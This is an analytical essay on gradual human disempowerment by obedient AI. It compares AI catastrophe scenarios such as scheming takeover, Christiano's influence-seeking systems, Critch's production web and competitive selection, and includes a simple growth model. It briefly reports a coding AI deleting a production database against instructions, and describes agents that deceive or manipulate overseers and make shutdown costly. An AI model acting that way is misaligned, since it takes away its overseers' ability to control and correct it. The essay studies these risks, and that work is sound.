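# Which AI safety measures fail against a loss of human influence that no AI intends

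## What it means to lose influence without an AI that seeks it

Much AI safety work prepares for an AI system that pursues its own goal against the people who built it. But people could also lose their influence over the economy, the state and culture without any such system, by handing one role after another to AIs that do the job better or more cheaply. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gave this possibility its name. Safeguards that catch a disobedient AI may not prevent this loss of influence, because it can happen even when every AI does what it is told.

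In the first year, the managers of an imaginary freight company give route planning to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks of many steps on their own, and the routes improve. In the second year the agents also set prices, because a rival's agents already do, which lets the rival quote within seconds. By the fifth year they draft the investment plan, and the board approves it after a short discussion because nobody on the board can improve on it. No agent has disobeyed an instruction, hidden anything or sought access that its task did not require. The managers keep the legal right to overrule any decision, but they use it less every year.

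The careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours describes much the same sequence in its profile of the problem, *Gradual disempowerment*. The first firms to adopt AI succeed, so their competitors copy them. Later, a board tries to change direction against the advice of its AI systems, and the share price falls because the systems had the better strategy.

Companies can already take the early steps. In October 2026, CBS News reported in *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop* that large technology companies were releasing new AI assistants almost daily. Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, notes that Waymo's driverless cars had covered more than 270 million miles by June, with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same roads. The reliability of general-purpose agents, by contrast, still lags well behind their capability. Skorburg expects most ways of closing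 that gap to involve rebuilding human work around AI, and worries about this more than about an AI rebellion.

### The terms

*Influence* is the difference that people's wishes make to what happens. A board that approves every plan because it has no workable alternative has authority but very little influence. *Delegation* means letting an AI decide or act without a person judging each case. *Displacement* goes further, with AI replacing people in work and decisions to the point where their influence over outcomes shrinks.

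A *goal-directed* AI chooses actions because they bring about some outcome, and does so across varied situations. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) calls an agent goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal, as a chess program prefers winning to losing. A language model that has only learned to reproduce the patterns of human text does not meet this criterion. Developers typically add goals afterwards, when they train the model to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly.

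Researchers disagree about whether this property can be measured. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) examines attempts to detect it from a system's behaviour and internal activations, and concludes that objective measurement is impossible. The freight company's predicament is the same either way. Its agents may well have goals, such as a low cost per mile, but they have none that their owner would object to.

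*Power-seeking* means acquiring resources, access or freedom from oversight beyond what the assigned task permits. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales gives the usual reason to expect it, which is that resources such as money and technology help with almost any goal, so systems with very different goals might all try to get them. The agents at the freight company end up controlling a great deal of money, but only because the managers put them in charge of it.

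The term *intent alignment* comes from Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. His *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018) calls an AI aligned with an operator H when it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". This definition concerns the AI's motive, not its competence. An assistant that buys apples because it believes H likes them is aligned even if H prefers oranges. The freight company's agents also meet the definition. Because it concerns one AI and its operator, it doesn't cover what happens when ten thousand operators each get what they asked for.

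### The argument in six steps

Kulveit and colleagues build their case from six claims:

1. Economies, governments and other large societal systems are "fairly aligned" with people at present. They broadly produce outcomes that people want, though nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. This alignment has two supports. People steer the systems explicitly, for instance by voting and by choosing what to buy. The systems also run on human labour and thought, and that dependence ties them to human needs even where nobody is steering.
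3. If the systems come to need less human labour and thought, both supports weaken, and outcomes might drift away from what people want.
4. The systems already reward some things that are bad for people. AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do, which would widen the drift.
5. The systems affect one another. A rich industry can buy influence over regulation, and friendlier regulation can make it richer.
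6. If several systems drift together, people will probably end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and in the extreme unable to keep themselves alive. Kulveit and colleagues count this as an existential catastrophe, a permanent loss of humanity's potential.

They argue that no step in the drift requires an AI that seeks power, and that it can happen even while every AI system correctly follows the goals its operators set.

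The argument depends most on its third and sixth claims, and both are conditional. The third holds only if AI replaces human work in every area, whereas earlier machines took over narrow tasks and people moved on to others. The sixth holds only if the drift continues until nobody can reverse it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, disputes this second condition. In Jedlička's reading, Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes things worse, and depict a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Jedlička thinks this fits poorly with the history of technology, in which people have organised against inventions as well as for them, and expects AI to provoke serious social conflict that could divert or reverse the trend.

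Kulveit and colleagues address why people wouldn't notice and stop the process. They argue that the pressures spill over: if voters try to protect jobs through the state, the companies that profit from automation will spend part of the proceeds on changing the state's policy. This explains why resistance might fail without establishing that it will, and Jedlička is right that the paper gives opposition little room. Together, the two accounts suggest that timing matters a good deal, because people who want to resist must use the same means of influence that displacement weakens.

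### Explicit control and implicit protection

The second claim sets this argument apart from older complaints about automation. *Explicit control* is what people do on purpose to steer a system, such as voting, striking, boycotting, donating, or refusing to work for an industry they dislike. *Implicit protection* is the protection people get because the system cannot run without them, whether or not anyone intends it.

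Kulveit and colleagues illustrate the implicit kind with a cup of coffee. Farmers, agricultural scientists, logistics workers and baristas supply it mostly out of self-interest, and the customer can pay because the customer also does useful work. Coffee drinkers can do well without anyone caring about them. In the US, labour has received around 60% of national output for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up roughly 70% of it. People are both the producers and the buyers in most transactions, so the pursuit of profit often ends up serving human wants.

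Culture has also depended on people, because ideas and practices needed them to spread. A practice that ruined the people who followed it tended to disappear with them. States, too, have needed people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Because of this dependence, a system that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed, though Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that the dependence never ruled out atrocity.

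Explicit control depends on implicit protection more than it seems to. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, and a boycott works because the boycotters have money, which most of them earn by working. If employers no longer need workers, the right to strike can remain in law but be nearly useless. This dependence would also make the loss hard to foresee. Statutes and election results are public, but there is no record of how institutions behave when they no longer need people, because no such institutions have existed.

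### Relative and absolute disempowerment

How bad this would be depends on how far it goes. Under *relative disempowerment*, people stay well off but steer a shrinking share of events. Kulveit and colleagues imagine labour's share of output falling towards zero while people live comfortably on capital income, redistribution or a universal basic income. In this scenario, the economy grows fast, but more and more of the growth goes into computing infrastructure and other activity that serves AI operations, and AI systems make a growing proportion of economic decisions. For culture, they draw a comparison with many Indigenous cultures in North America, which now produce more elaborate art and reach wider audiences than before but remain marginal within the states around them. In politics, elections continue while officials rely on AI to draft, carry out and interpret the law.

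*Absolute disempowerment* means that people can no longer meet even their basic needs. AI-run businesses might outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, making necessities unaffordable even though the economy looks rich in economic statistics. Supply chains that people depend on might decay because too little money flows through them. Some goods, especially entertainment, could stay cheap throughout.

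Prosperity can hide the approach of either condition. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues plot, wages rise early in automation and then collapse before it is complete, so a worker who judged by pay would see no cause for alarm until late.

Relative disempowerment leads to absolute disempowerment only if AI-run activity competes with people for the same scarce resources and no institution holds enough back for them. Some researchers regard relative disempowerment as a catastrophe by itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists it as a separate endpoint, in which people remain numerous and prosperous but permanently lose meaningful influence over where civilisation goes, perhaps while keeping their formal authority. Others might not mind this outcome, and 80,000 Hours concedes that a happy society managed by benevolent AI could look like a utopia. The worry is that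 humanity would end up there, or somewhere much worse, without having chosen it.

### Why handing over tasks is not yet losing power

Bales shows that a gain in power for AI systems doesn't necessarily mean a loss for people. He distinguishes *power-over*, the ability to get others to do what they otherwise wouldn't, from *power-to*, the capacity to do a broad range of things. If one party has illegitimate power over another, the other is disempowered by definition. But one party can gain power-to without anyone else losing it. When a researcher cures cancer, she gains wealth and her patients gain years of life, so all of them can do more. The familiar argument about AI seeking money and technology is about power-to. To show that humans would be disempowered, it also has to explain how the AI's gain would leave people with less power.

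Bales distinguishes three kinds of loss people might suffer. In *domination*, AI holds illegitimate power over people. In *incapacitation*, people lose the capacity to build a good life, which includes food, shelter and social ties. In *disenfranchisement*, humanity as a species loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. Relative disempowerment, in these terms, is disenfranchisement without incapacitation, and absolute disempowerment is both. Bales gives an example of relative disempowerment in which people flourish on Earth while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy, but leaves it somewhat open whether this counts as disempowerment at all.

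Bales's paper concerns takeover, in which AI actively seizes power, and it finds the case for radical disempowerment strongest if AI systems have goals of vast scale and duration. Systems with narrow goals would have little reason to seek control of civilisation. In the footnotes, Bales allows that many such systems might together incapacitate or disenfranchise people without aiming to, much as locusts strip a field, but leaves the matter aside because interactions among many systems would need a paper of their own. Gradual disempowerment is the kind of problem Bales leaves aside. Kulveit and colleagues describe mechanisms for it, but not the detailed model of interacting systems that Bales thinks is needed.

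The managers can therefore let agents plan the routes without losing power. If the time saved lets them decide something they never had time for, such as whether to open a new line, they have gained influence. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* makes the same point about programmers, who might have AI write all of their code without losing any power. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which looks at how people use language models in practice, also distinguishes deferring to an AI from being disempowered by it. But it adds that workers will probably face competition from teams of people and AI before they face autonomous AI. If those teams win because they are more efficient, while their output reflects human values less well, the drift can begin while a person is still nominally in charge of every decision.

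Delegation becomes a loss of influence when people can no longer take the decision back without consequences they can't bear. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* defines permanent disempowerment as the loss of influence combined with the permanent absence of any realistic means to restore it. The paper scores effective human agency, *H*<sub>agency</sub>, from 0 (none) to 1 (strong), and separately defines *Q*<sub>agency</sub>, which is low when permanent loss is likely. People might have very little influence today and still be able to recover it. The freight company's board is in roughly that position in the fifth year, if someone at the company still knows how to price a shipment.

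### Influence compared with what?

All of this assumes that people have influence to lose. The essay *preconditions of gradual disempowerment* (2026) disputes the first of the six claims and questions how Kulveit and colleagues know that today's systems are "fairly aligned". It cites the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, who in 2014 analysed 1,779 US policy issues from 1981 to 2002. When a majority of citizens disagreed with economic elites or organised interests, the majority generally lost, and even fairly large majorities in favour of change generally didn't get it. In *ten different ways of thinking about gradual disempowerment*, a co-author of the 2025 paper concedes part of the point, saying that advertising, corporate media and money in politics arguably disempower people already, which leaves it unclear how far back the process goes.

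The objection is sound, and answering it requires choosing between two baselines. The first is the influence of humanity as a whole, no matter which people hold it. Bales's disenfranchisement uses this baseline so strictly that a world run on one dictator's whims would not count as disenfranchised. Gilens and Page's result is no evidence of loss by this standard, because the elites who win are people. The second baseline is the influence of ordinary people, and here the result matters. If most citizens already lose most contested policy questions, AI would be adding to *power concentration*, in which a few people keep influence and the rest lose it.

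80,000 Hours argues that, despite wars and pollution, societal systems have let humanity grow more numerous, richer and longer-lived. This is compatible with Gilens and Page's finding that citizens have little explicit control, meaning that policy only weakly follows what they say they want. Citizens who lost policy contests still received wages and schooling from institutions that needed them as workers. If explicit control was already that weak, this implicit protection has mattered more than most people suppose, and losing it would harm ordinary people more than a healthy democracy's record would suggest.

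## Sorting catastrophe scenarios by whether an AI must want something

The freight company's managers lose their influence although their agents have no goal that the owner would object to. Most well-known stories of AI catastrophe contain an AI with an objectionable goal, but in some of them the catastrophe would happen without that goal. One way to check is to remove the AI's own goals from the story and keep everything else, including its abilities, the access people have granted it and the competition around it. "Own goals" here means goals that the operator neither gave the AI nor would accept on learning of them. If the catastrophe still follows, the scenario doesn't depend on an AI wanting anything.

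The philosopher Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximiser scenario clearly depends on the AI wanting something. In the version retold in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024), a superintelligent AI receives the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. It might kill people so that they can't switch it off, and turn their bodies into paperclips. An equally capable AI that used only means the operator would accept would make a lot of paperclips without killing anyone.

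For choosing safeguards, a single yes or no isn't enough. Three further questions help:

- Must an AI seek power, beyond what its task permits?
- Must an AI disobey its operator?
- Must a human seek power?

Whether an AI disobeys, whether it gains power and whether it seeks power are separate questions. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in a report for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, mention a coding AI that wiped an entire production database after explicit instructions to change nothing. It disobeyed without gaining any power. If AI systems seize the ministries on a general's orders, they control a great deal without having disobeyed the general, who is the one seeking power. It also matters who loses influence. The general's coup transfers it from most people to a few, whereas the paperclip maximiser leaves nobody with any.

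### Accident, misuse and structure

Analysts used to divide AI risks mainly into misuse and accidents. In misuse, a person uses AI to do harm, for instance by faking a video to disrupt an election. In an accident, a system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm. They added a third perspective, on what researchers now call *structural risk*, which comes from the incentives and relations among actors rather than from one actor's malice or one system's fault.

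Their first illustration is the European railways before the First World War. Interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which may have helped turn a crisis into a general war, though historians still dispute how much the railways mattered. The trains ran as intended, and nobody misused them.

Uber's fatal self-driving car crash in 2018 looked much more like an accident, and commentators at first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency braking because they feared an oversensitive car would look bad beside its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit.

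Zwetsloot and Dafoe treat a risk as structural if changing one agent's behaviour would leave it roughly the same, so they care more about the conditions that made a disaster likely than about what triggered it. The sorting test changes every AI at once rather than a single agent, but it changes only their goals. A scenario can therefore be structural in their sense and still need AIs with goals of their own, for instance if competition pushes every developer to release systems that seek power.

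The three categories overlap, as the Uber case suggests and as *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* points out. They also differ in what they imply about blame. In the discussion under *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah observed that people call the Boeing 737 MAX disasters accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" suggests that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. Calling the Uber case structural would therefore understate Uber's blame. Blame is irrelevant to the sorting test, since a company can be reckless in what it delegates to an AI that wants nothing.

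### Catastrophes that no single villain plans

Part I of Christiano's *What failure looks like* (March 2019) argues that trial and error works well on goals people can measure quickly and badly on the rest. It can find which messages persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not whether Alice would help to create the society Bob wants. Machine learning widens the gap between results on the two kinds of goal. In Christiano's scenario, police forces drive down complaints and raise the reported sense of security, eventually by hiding their failures and intimidating citizens. Companies pursue profit by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. People correct these measures for a while, until the whole system becomes too complex for unaided human reasoning. Christiano calls this "going out with a whimper" and thinks there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

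Part II, "going out with a bang", adds systems that want influence. Training selects for systems that perform well, and an influence-seeking system performs well as long as doing so is the best way to gain influence. Giving more responsibility to systems that seem nice only makes seeming nice the best strategy. These systems behave usefully until their incentives change, which happens when a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack leaves society unable to recover from a wave of failures.

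In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch tells stories of catastrophes that no single person or machine causes. In the best known, the production web, competing firms sell software that recommends more profitable decisions, and managers soon let it run their staff. Companies that hold back fall behind. The automated companies in materials, construction, property and utilities start trading with one another, and together with robotic manufacturers they can eventually operate without any outside input.

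In the first version of this scenario, the companies switch to purely digital currencies, which leaves auditors with little to follow. Their goods are so cheap that nobody can bring an antitrust case based on harm to consumers. Board members can't tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. By the time everyone is sure something is wrong, people depend on the companies too heavily to stop them, and farmland, drinking water and oxygen gradually run out. In a second version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do, and in a third, the banks automate and keep up. All three versions end the same way, which is partly why Critch doubts that fixing one AI system or one company would be enough.

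In the flash war, a much shorter scenario, two countries build AI systems to watch each other's weapons, hoping to deter an attack. Each country sets its system to retaliate with everything it has if the system detects an attack. One system malfunctions, and the resulting war kills everybody. Critch also tells a version in which the systems alert people who are under public orders to retaliate, and those people act on the false alarm.

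Kasirzadeh contrasts "decisive" catastrophes, such as the paperclip maximiser, with an *accumulative* kind, in which smaller disruptions weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Her example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth, and fabricated media have made rational public debate almost impossible. An AI-driven cyberattack then blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, governments fail to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Jedlička's objection to one-sided feedback applies here too, because Kasirzadeh's diagram allows for local recoveries but they play little part in the story.

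In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Hendrycks argues that AI agents could meet the three conditions under which natural selection operates, which are that individuals vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. An agent with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one with the rule "don't break the law", so it will tend to win business, and other companies will copy it. Hendrycks calls the favoured agents selfish, but the word describes their behaviour, not their intentions. An AI that takes over a task and leaves a person without work often counts as selfish in this sense. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, also counts an AI that helps people build more intelligent but less interpretable successors.

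### The scenarios side by side

The table applies the test and the further questions to these stories and to the more familiar dangers of takeover, misuse and a coup. A *scheming* AI pretends to share its developers' aims while pursuing its own.

| Scenario | Does it follow without the AI's own goals? | Must an AI seek power? | Must an AI disobey? | Must a human seek power? | Who loses influence? | Reason |
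|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover by a scheming AI | No | Yes | Yes | No | Everyone | Without a hidden goal, the AI has no motive to deceive anyone. |
| Misuse, such as an engineered pathogen | Yes | No | No | No, but someone must intend harm | The victims, possibly everyone | The user supplies the aim, and the AI only has to be competent. |
| AI-assisted coup | Yes | No | No | Yes | Most people | Obedient machines replace the soldiers and officials who might have refused. |
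| "Whimper" (Part I) | Largely | No | Not the letter of its instructions | No | Everyone | People chose the measures that the AI pursues too well. |
| "Bang" (Part II) | No | Yes | Yes | No | Everyone | Systems abandon their tasks once that serves their influence better. |
| Production web | Partly | No | Unclear | No | Everyone | Competition removes the managers, but the companies' trained objectives also matter. |
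| Flash war | Yes | No | No | No | Everyone | A false alarm sets off retaliation that a government ordered in advance. |
| Accumulative collapse | Yes | No | No | No, though attackers appear in the 2040 story | Everyone | Any sufficiently large shock can bring down a weakened society. |
| Selection for selfish AIs | Partly | Only at the later stage | Only at the later stage | No | Everyone | Competition starts the handover, and power-seeking agents then speed it up. |
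| Gradual disempowerment | Yes | No | No | No | Everyone, though a few may keep influence for longer | Each company or state replaces people for ordinary competitive reasons. |

Only the takeover and "bang" scenarios clearly require an AI with goals of its own. That count doesn't show how likely such scenarios are, because anyone could add ten more takeover stories to the list. A monitor that looks for disobedience could catch something in those two scenarios and in the later stage of the one from Hendrycks. It would find nothing wrong in a coup by machines that follow the plotters' orders, where an AI that disobeyed would be the safeguard.

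The second-to-last column is less certain for gradual disempowerment than for the other scenarios. Kulveit and colleagues note that the economic debate has mostly been about AI concentrating power in a small group of people. They think much power could instead pass to AI systems, partly because AI labour would be too fast, large and complex for anyone, even its owners, to oversee closely.

### Where the answer is unclear

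Critch's production web involves misalignment. Each company loosely aims to maximise production, but its true objectives are "large and opaque networks of parameters" that training shaped during the early software boom. Nobody chose them in any detail, and people eventually discover that these objectives conflict with human survival.

If every company instead did what its board wanted, a worried board could order its company to stop draining the rivers, and the company would stop. It might lose business to a rival whose board gave no such order, so the story could still end badly, but it would do so through human decisions that a law or a treaty could change. The managers' displacement passes the sorting test easily, while the final destruction passes only if boards and governments fail to use the control they would still have.

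Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, retell the story with companies that instead pursue a mixture of profitability, size, market share and social status, which they learned to do by imitating human business leaders. These companies act more as their owners would have, but they still use up resources that people need, such as water. A company can therefore serve its owners faithfully and still be disastrous for everyone else. This version is closer to gradual disempowerment than the earlier one, although the companies' objectives are still opaque and the boards still can't tell what the companies are doing.

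One reviewer of the original post praised it for showing that AI risk need not be about agency. Another accepted that such problems exist but thought that "the bulk of the problem IS about agency" and called the post a distraction. Both could agree on every row of the table, since they disagree about which scenarios are most likely or most serious.

Christiano's "whimper" raises a different difficulty, because *What failure looks like* presents both of its parts as the main problems "if we fail to solve intent alignment". A police AI that suppresses complaints satisfies the measure its operators set, but they presumably wanted less crime, so by Christiano's definition the AI is not trying to do what they want. The sorting test leaves the measure in place because people set it, though an intent-aligned AI might have warned them about it. Christiano also finds no clear line between a measure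 that has broken down completely and a system that isn't pursuing the measure at all.

One commenter thought the post's calm tone would mislead readers. The commenter argued that every effective army would be robotic by that stage, so AI systems with badly chosen goals would end up controlling military force that people couldn't resist. If so, the "whimper" might end much like a takeover.

Power-seeking can also worsen a scenario that could happen without it. Christiano expects influence-seeking systems, if they become entrenched, to push the world of Part I rapidly into one where people lose control entirely. Hendrycks expects power-seeking agents to manipulate their overseers into delegating more, and to embed themselves in power grids and financial systems so that switching them off would be disruptive. Either would be easy in a society that has already handed over most of its decisions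 to AI.

The argument from natural selection also exposes a weakness in the sorting test. The test removes the AIs' goals from a scenario and keeps the competition, but if Hendrycks is right, competition would produce such goals again. Developers might start with obedient agents and, by copying whichever ones won the most business, end up with agents that evade oversight. The world would then have moved from the last row of the table to the first without anyone deciding on it. Hendrycks allows that unprecedented global coordination could prevent this. Rules that punish developers for such agents would also weaken the selection. Without such measures, showing that today's systems have no objectionable goals gives limited reassurance about their successors.

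### Sorting by accountability, pace, damage or first cause

Critch and Russell's own taxonomy follows the people who create the technology. It borrows from the fault trees of safety engineering, in which a series of yes-or-no questions gives every case a place. If no unified group is accountable for creating the technology, the harm belongs to Type 1, *diffusion of responsibility*. Otherwise it depends on what the creators expected and wanted:

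- Type 2: they expected no major impact.
- Type 3: they expected a major impact but no substantial risk.
- Type 4: they anticipated harm and went ahead without intending it.
- Type 5: they intended harm and were not acting for a state.
- Type 6: they intended harm and were acting for a state.

Their real-world example of Type 1 is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and took more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market in minutes. People later reversed the damage. The tree suits a regulator who needs to know whom to hold responsible, but it has no separate category for a scheming AI. A takeover by one could count as Type 2, 3 or 4, depending on what its developer had foreseen, and Type 4 would also include a company knowingly selling an addictive app.

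Kasirzadeh divides catastrophes by their pace and number of causes. How fast a disaster arrives is a separate matter from whether an AI wants something. The flash war kills everyone quickly without involving an AI's goals, while Christiano's influence-seekers, which do have goals, may spend years making themselves useful.

Stix and colleagues sort scenarios of *loss of control* by the damage they do. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios and judged only 12 concrete enough to estimate their economic cost. *Deviation* is harmful but fairly easy to contain. *Bounded* loss of control does great damage that people can still contain, perhaps at great expense. *Strict* loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, for example human extinction. The trigger can be misalignment or a plain malfunction, so their scheme doesn't require an AI that wants anything. They expect occasional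 malfunctions even if someone solves alignment.

But Stix and colleagues leave out human disempowerment because its nature is too uncertain for their method. The method would have measured it poorly anyway, because it uses economic cost as a proxy for both severity and persistence, and the economy grows under relative disempowerment. Some official definitions would miss it too. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which they quote, refers to people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The freight company's managers still have that ability, even though they can't afford to use it.

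*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a failure-mode analysis from October 2026, can better account for a loss of human influence that no AI intends because it separates how a catastrophe starts from how it ends. It lists four starting mechanisms (autonomous misalignment, harmful human use, organisational failure and competitive deployment) and three possible endings (extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation and permanent disempowerment). Only the first mechanism requires an AI with objectives of its own. In this analysis, the mechanisms can also interact, as when competition selects for power-seeking agents.

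It also gives permanent disempowerment its own causal sequence, which begins when people transfer authority to AI and ends when they can no longer take it back. This requires no acute disaster. Each step needs its own evidence, and evidence that companies are delegating more supports only the first. People might keep real decision rights, the ability to replace the AI, or institutions that can change the arrangement. Anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment has to explain why all of these would fail, and Kulveit and colleagues attribute much of that failure to competition.

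## How competition moves decisions from people to AI

The freight company's managers let agents set prices because a rival's agents already did. They didn't have to believe this was a better way to run a business. Kulveit and colleagues name four incentives that push firms towards such choices: competitive pressure, scalability asymmetries, governance gaps and anticipatory disinvestment. These act at different points in a process that begins when a firm hands over one small task and can end with nobody able to take the work back.

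### From one cheap task to a costly reversal

A firm may hand a task to AI before the AI can do it as well as a good employee. Suppose a clerk's quote costs the freight company $15 and an agent's costs 10 cents, but one in ten of the agent's quotes contains a mistake. If a mistake costs $20 to fix, the agent's quotes cost $2.10 each on average, and the company saves money despite the errors. If a mistake loses a customer worth $200, they cost $20.10 each, and the clerk keeps the job. Firms therefore tend to delegate first where errors cost little, then more widely as AI makes fewer of them. According to ZDNET's *New MIT jobs report* (2026), researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) estimate that by 2029 AI could succeed at most of the tasks they studied 80% to 95% of the time, though only at a minimally sufficient quality.

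The first firm to delegate decisions to AI gains more than the salary it saves, because it can copy an AI agent but not an employee. A good dispatcher takes years to train, while an agent that can price one route can price ten thousand, day and night, as soon as the firm pays for the computing. Investors have a reason to prefer firms that can expand this way.

Rivals then copy the firm or lose ground to it. Kulveit and colleagues expect this competitive pressure to reach well beyond routine work, into investment and supply chains, where they think AI will eventually make faster and better decisions than people. The pressure also discourages human oversight. If a manager reads every quote before it goes out, the company still takes hours to answer, even though it has paid for a fast system. To keep up with a firm that has dropped this review, competitors have to drop it too, as well as adopt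 the software.

Gaps in regulation give employers another reason to choose AI over people. Hiring a clerk brings minimum wages, safety standards, social security contributions and income tax, while using an AI system brings few equivalent costs. Liability and data protection law can apply to automated decisions, so Kulveit and colleagues overstate the gap when they describe AI as operating in a "regulatory vacuum". But the difference in cost is real, and governments that want to remove it face competition from other countries. In one version of Critch's production web, countries with looser rules attract the automated companies, and stricter countries relax their rules or fall behind.

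Anticipatory disinvestment can start before AI can do the job. A student who expects AI to price freight in ten years has little reason to learn how, and a company that expects the same has little reason to teach her. If enough people act on this forecast, trained staff become scarce and firms need AI more. This helps make the forecast come true, even if the technology is less capable than people expected.

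By this stage, the change has become expensive to reverse. To return pricing to people in the fifth year, the freight company would have to find people who can do it, or train them for a year or two while customers go elsewhere. The difficulty depends largely on other firms. One company can dismiss its pricing staff and hire replacements later as long as its competitors keep training people, but not once they have all dismissed their pricing staff too.

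The people who still supervise AI may also get worse at supervising it. EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) summarises a position paper by Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi, who argue that users pay less attention when an agent keeps asking for approval, and that prolonged automation may erode the skills supervision requires. In a 2025 survey of 132 engineers and researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, some worried about losing the deeper skills they needed to write and criticise code.

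### A small selection model

Competition can shift an industry's decisions to AI even if no firm ever changes its policy. Imagine an industry with two kinds of firm. Firms of the first kind keep a person in every decision and grow 5% a year. The others delegate and grow 15%. At the start, the first kind produces 90% of output, so the odds between the two groups are 9 to 1. Each year multiplies those odds by 1.05/1.15, or about 0.913, and after *t* years they are

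9 × (1.05/1.15)<sup>*t*</sup>.

The groups are equal when this expression reaches 1, which happens after ln 9 / ln(1.15/1.05), or about 24 years.

| Year | Output of firms that keep people in every decision | Output of firms that delegate | First group's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| 10 | 147 | 40 | 78% |
| 24 | 290 | 286 | 50% |
| 50 | 1,032 | 10,837 | 9% |

Every AI in the model is obedient. The calculation does not depend on what an AI wants, so replacing each system with a more loyal one would not change the table unless loyalty also changed the growth rates. No one in the first group fails either. The group's output grows more than elevenfold in fifty years, and a manager there could have a successful career while its share of the industry fell from nine tenths to less than one tenth.

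The 24-year figure depends on assumptions that may well be false, so it is not a forecast. The most important assumption is that the growth gap stays constant. If delegating firms grew 7% a year instead of 15%, the groups would take about 116 years to become equal. If the advantage disappeared after ten years, the first group would stay at 78% permanently. There is some reason to expect the gap to shrink, because by year 50 the industry as a whole would be growing about 14% a year, and demand would have to keep up with that output.

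The model also leaves out customers who prefer human involvement. If buyers reserved 30% of their spending for firms that keep people in every decision, those firms' share could never fall below 30%. The model doesn't specify who owns the firms either, and the same people might own both kinds and profit from both. It also leaves out managers who see their share falling and switch, as the freight company's managers did, which would speed the process up.

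### Why correcting one firm changes little

Critch calls processes of this kind robust agent-agnostic processes. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* gives the example of a group of people walking to a restaurant. The process is *robust* because if something distracts one of them, the others keep going and the straggler hurries to catch up. It is *agent-agnostic* because whoever is at the front chooses the way, but the leader can change several times without affecting where the group eats, so an observer can predict the destination without knowing who will lead.

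In the industry, competitive pressure keeps the group together. Critch compares it to a control loop, which corrects deviations as a thermostat does, although he warns against imagining the process as a creature with intentions. If the freight company's board puts people back in charge of pricing, its customers drift to firms that still leave it to AI, and the way the industry sets prices doesn't change. The same pressure explains why all three versions of the production web end alike, since a firm that has automated only its managers or only its engineers can still gain by automating the rest.

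The selection model gives a rough idea of how little removing delegating firms achieves. Suppose a regulator closes half of them in the first year. The odds rise from 9 to 1 to 18 to 1, and the two groups become equal after about 32 years instead of 24. Closing half of them again later would add about eight more years. Slowing the delegating firms' growth to 7% instead would delay the point where the groups become equal by more than ninety years, without closing any firms. Closures change the groups' shares but not their growth rates, which matter much more over a few decades.

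This is why Critch distinguishes two kinds of intervention. One gives every agent, human or artificial, a strong preference against pushing people aside. The other reduces the pressure or makes dealings between firms more cooperative. Critch thinks both are valuable and arguably necessary, and adds that it is sometimes easier to talk a whole group out of going to a restaurant than to stop one person from going. A board that would never give up automated pricing on its own might accept a rule that also binds its competitors.

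A voluntary agreement not to automate probably wouldn't be enough. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models firms whose dismissed workers are also the industry's customers. Suppose, using invented numbers, that twenty firms can each save $30,000 by replacing one worker, and that each replacement costs the industry $40,000 in lost sales, spread evenly across the firms. A firm that automates saves $30,000 and loses only $2,000 from its own decision, so automating is the better choice whatever the others do. If all twenty automate, however, each saves $30,000 and loses $40,000. They would all be better off holding back, but any firm that promised to do so could gain by breaking its promise.

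The paper's model assumes that all firms are alike and all workers are alike, and its mechanism works only if people lose income faster than they find new work. The paper acknowledges that too few workers have been displaced so far for this effect to show. But it shows that excessive automation can hurt owners as well as workers, so a firm's decision to automate is poor evidence that its owners collectively benefit.

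Critch notes that companies have sometimes competed to be safer, and that competition may work differently from one industry to another, so the competitive process may be less robust in some industries. Airlines and hospitals, for instance, have more to lose from a bad decision than from a slow one.

### What companies have done so far

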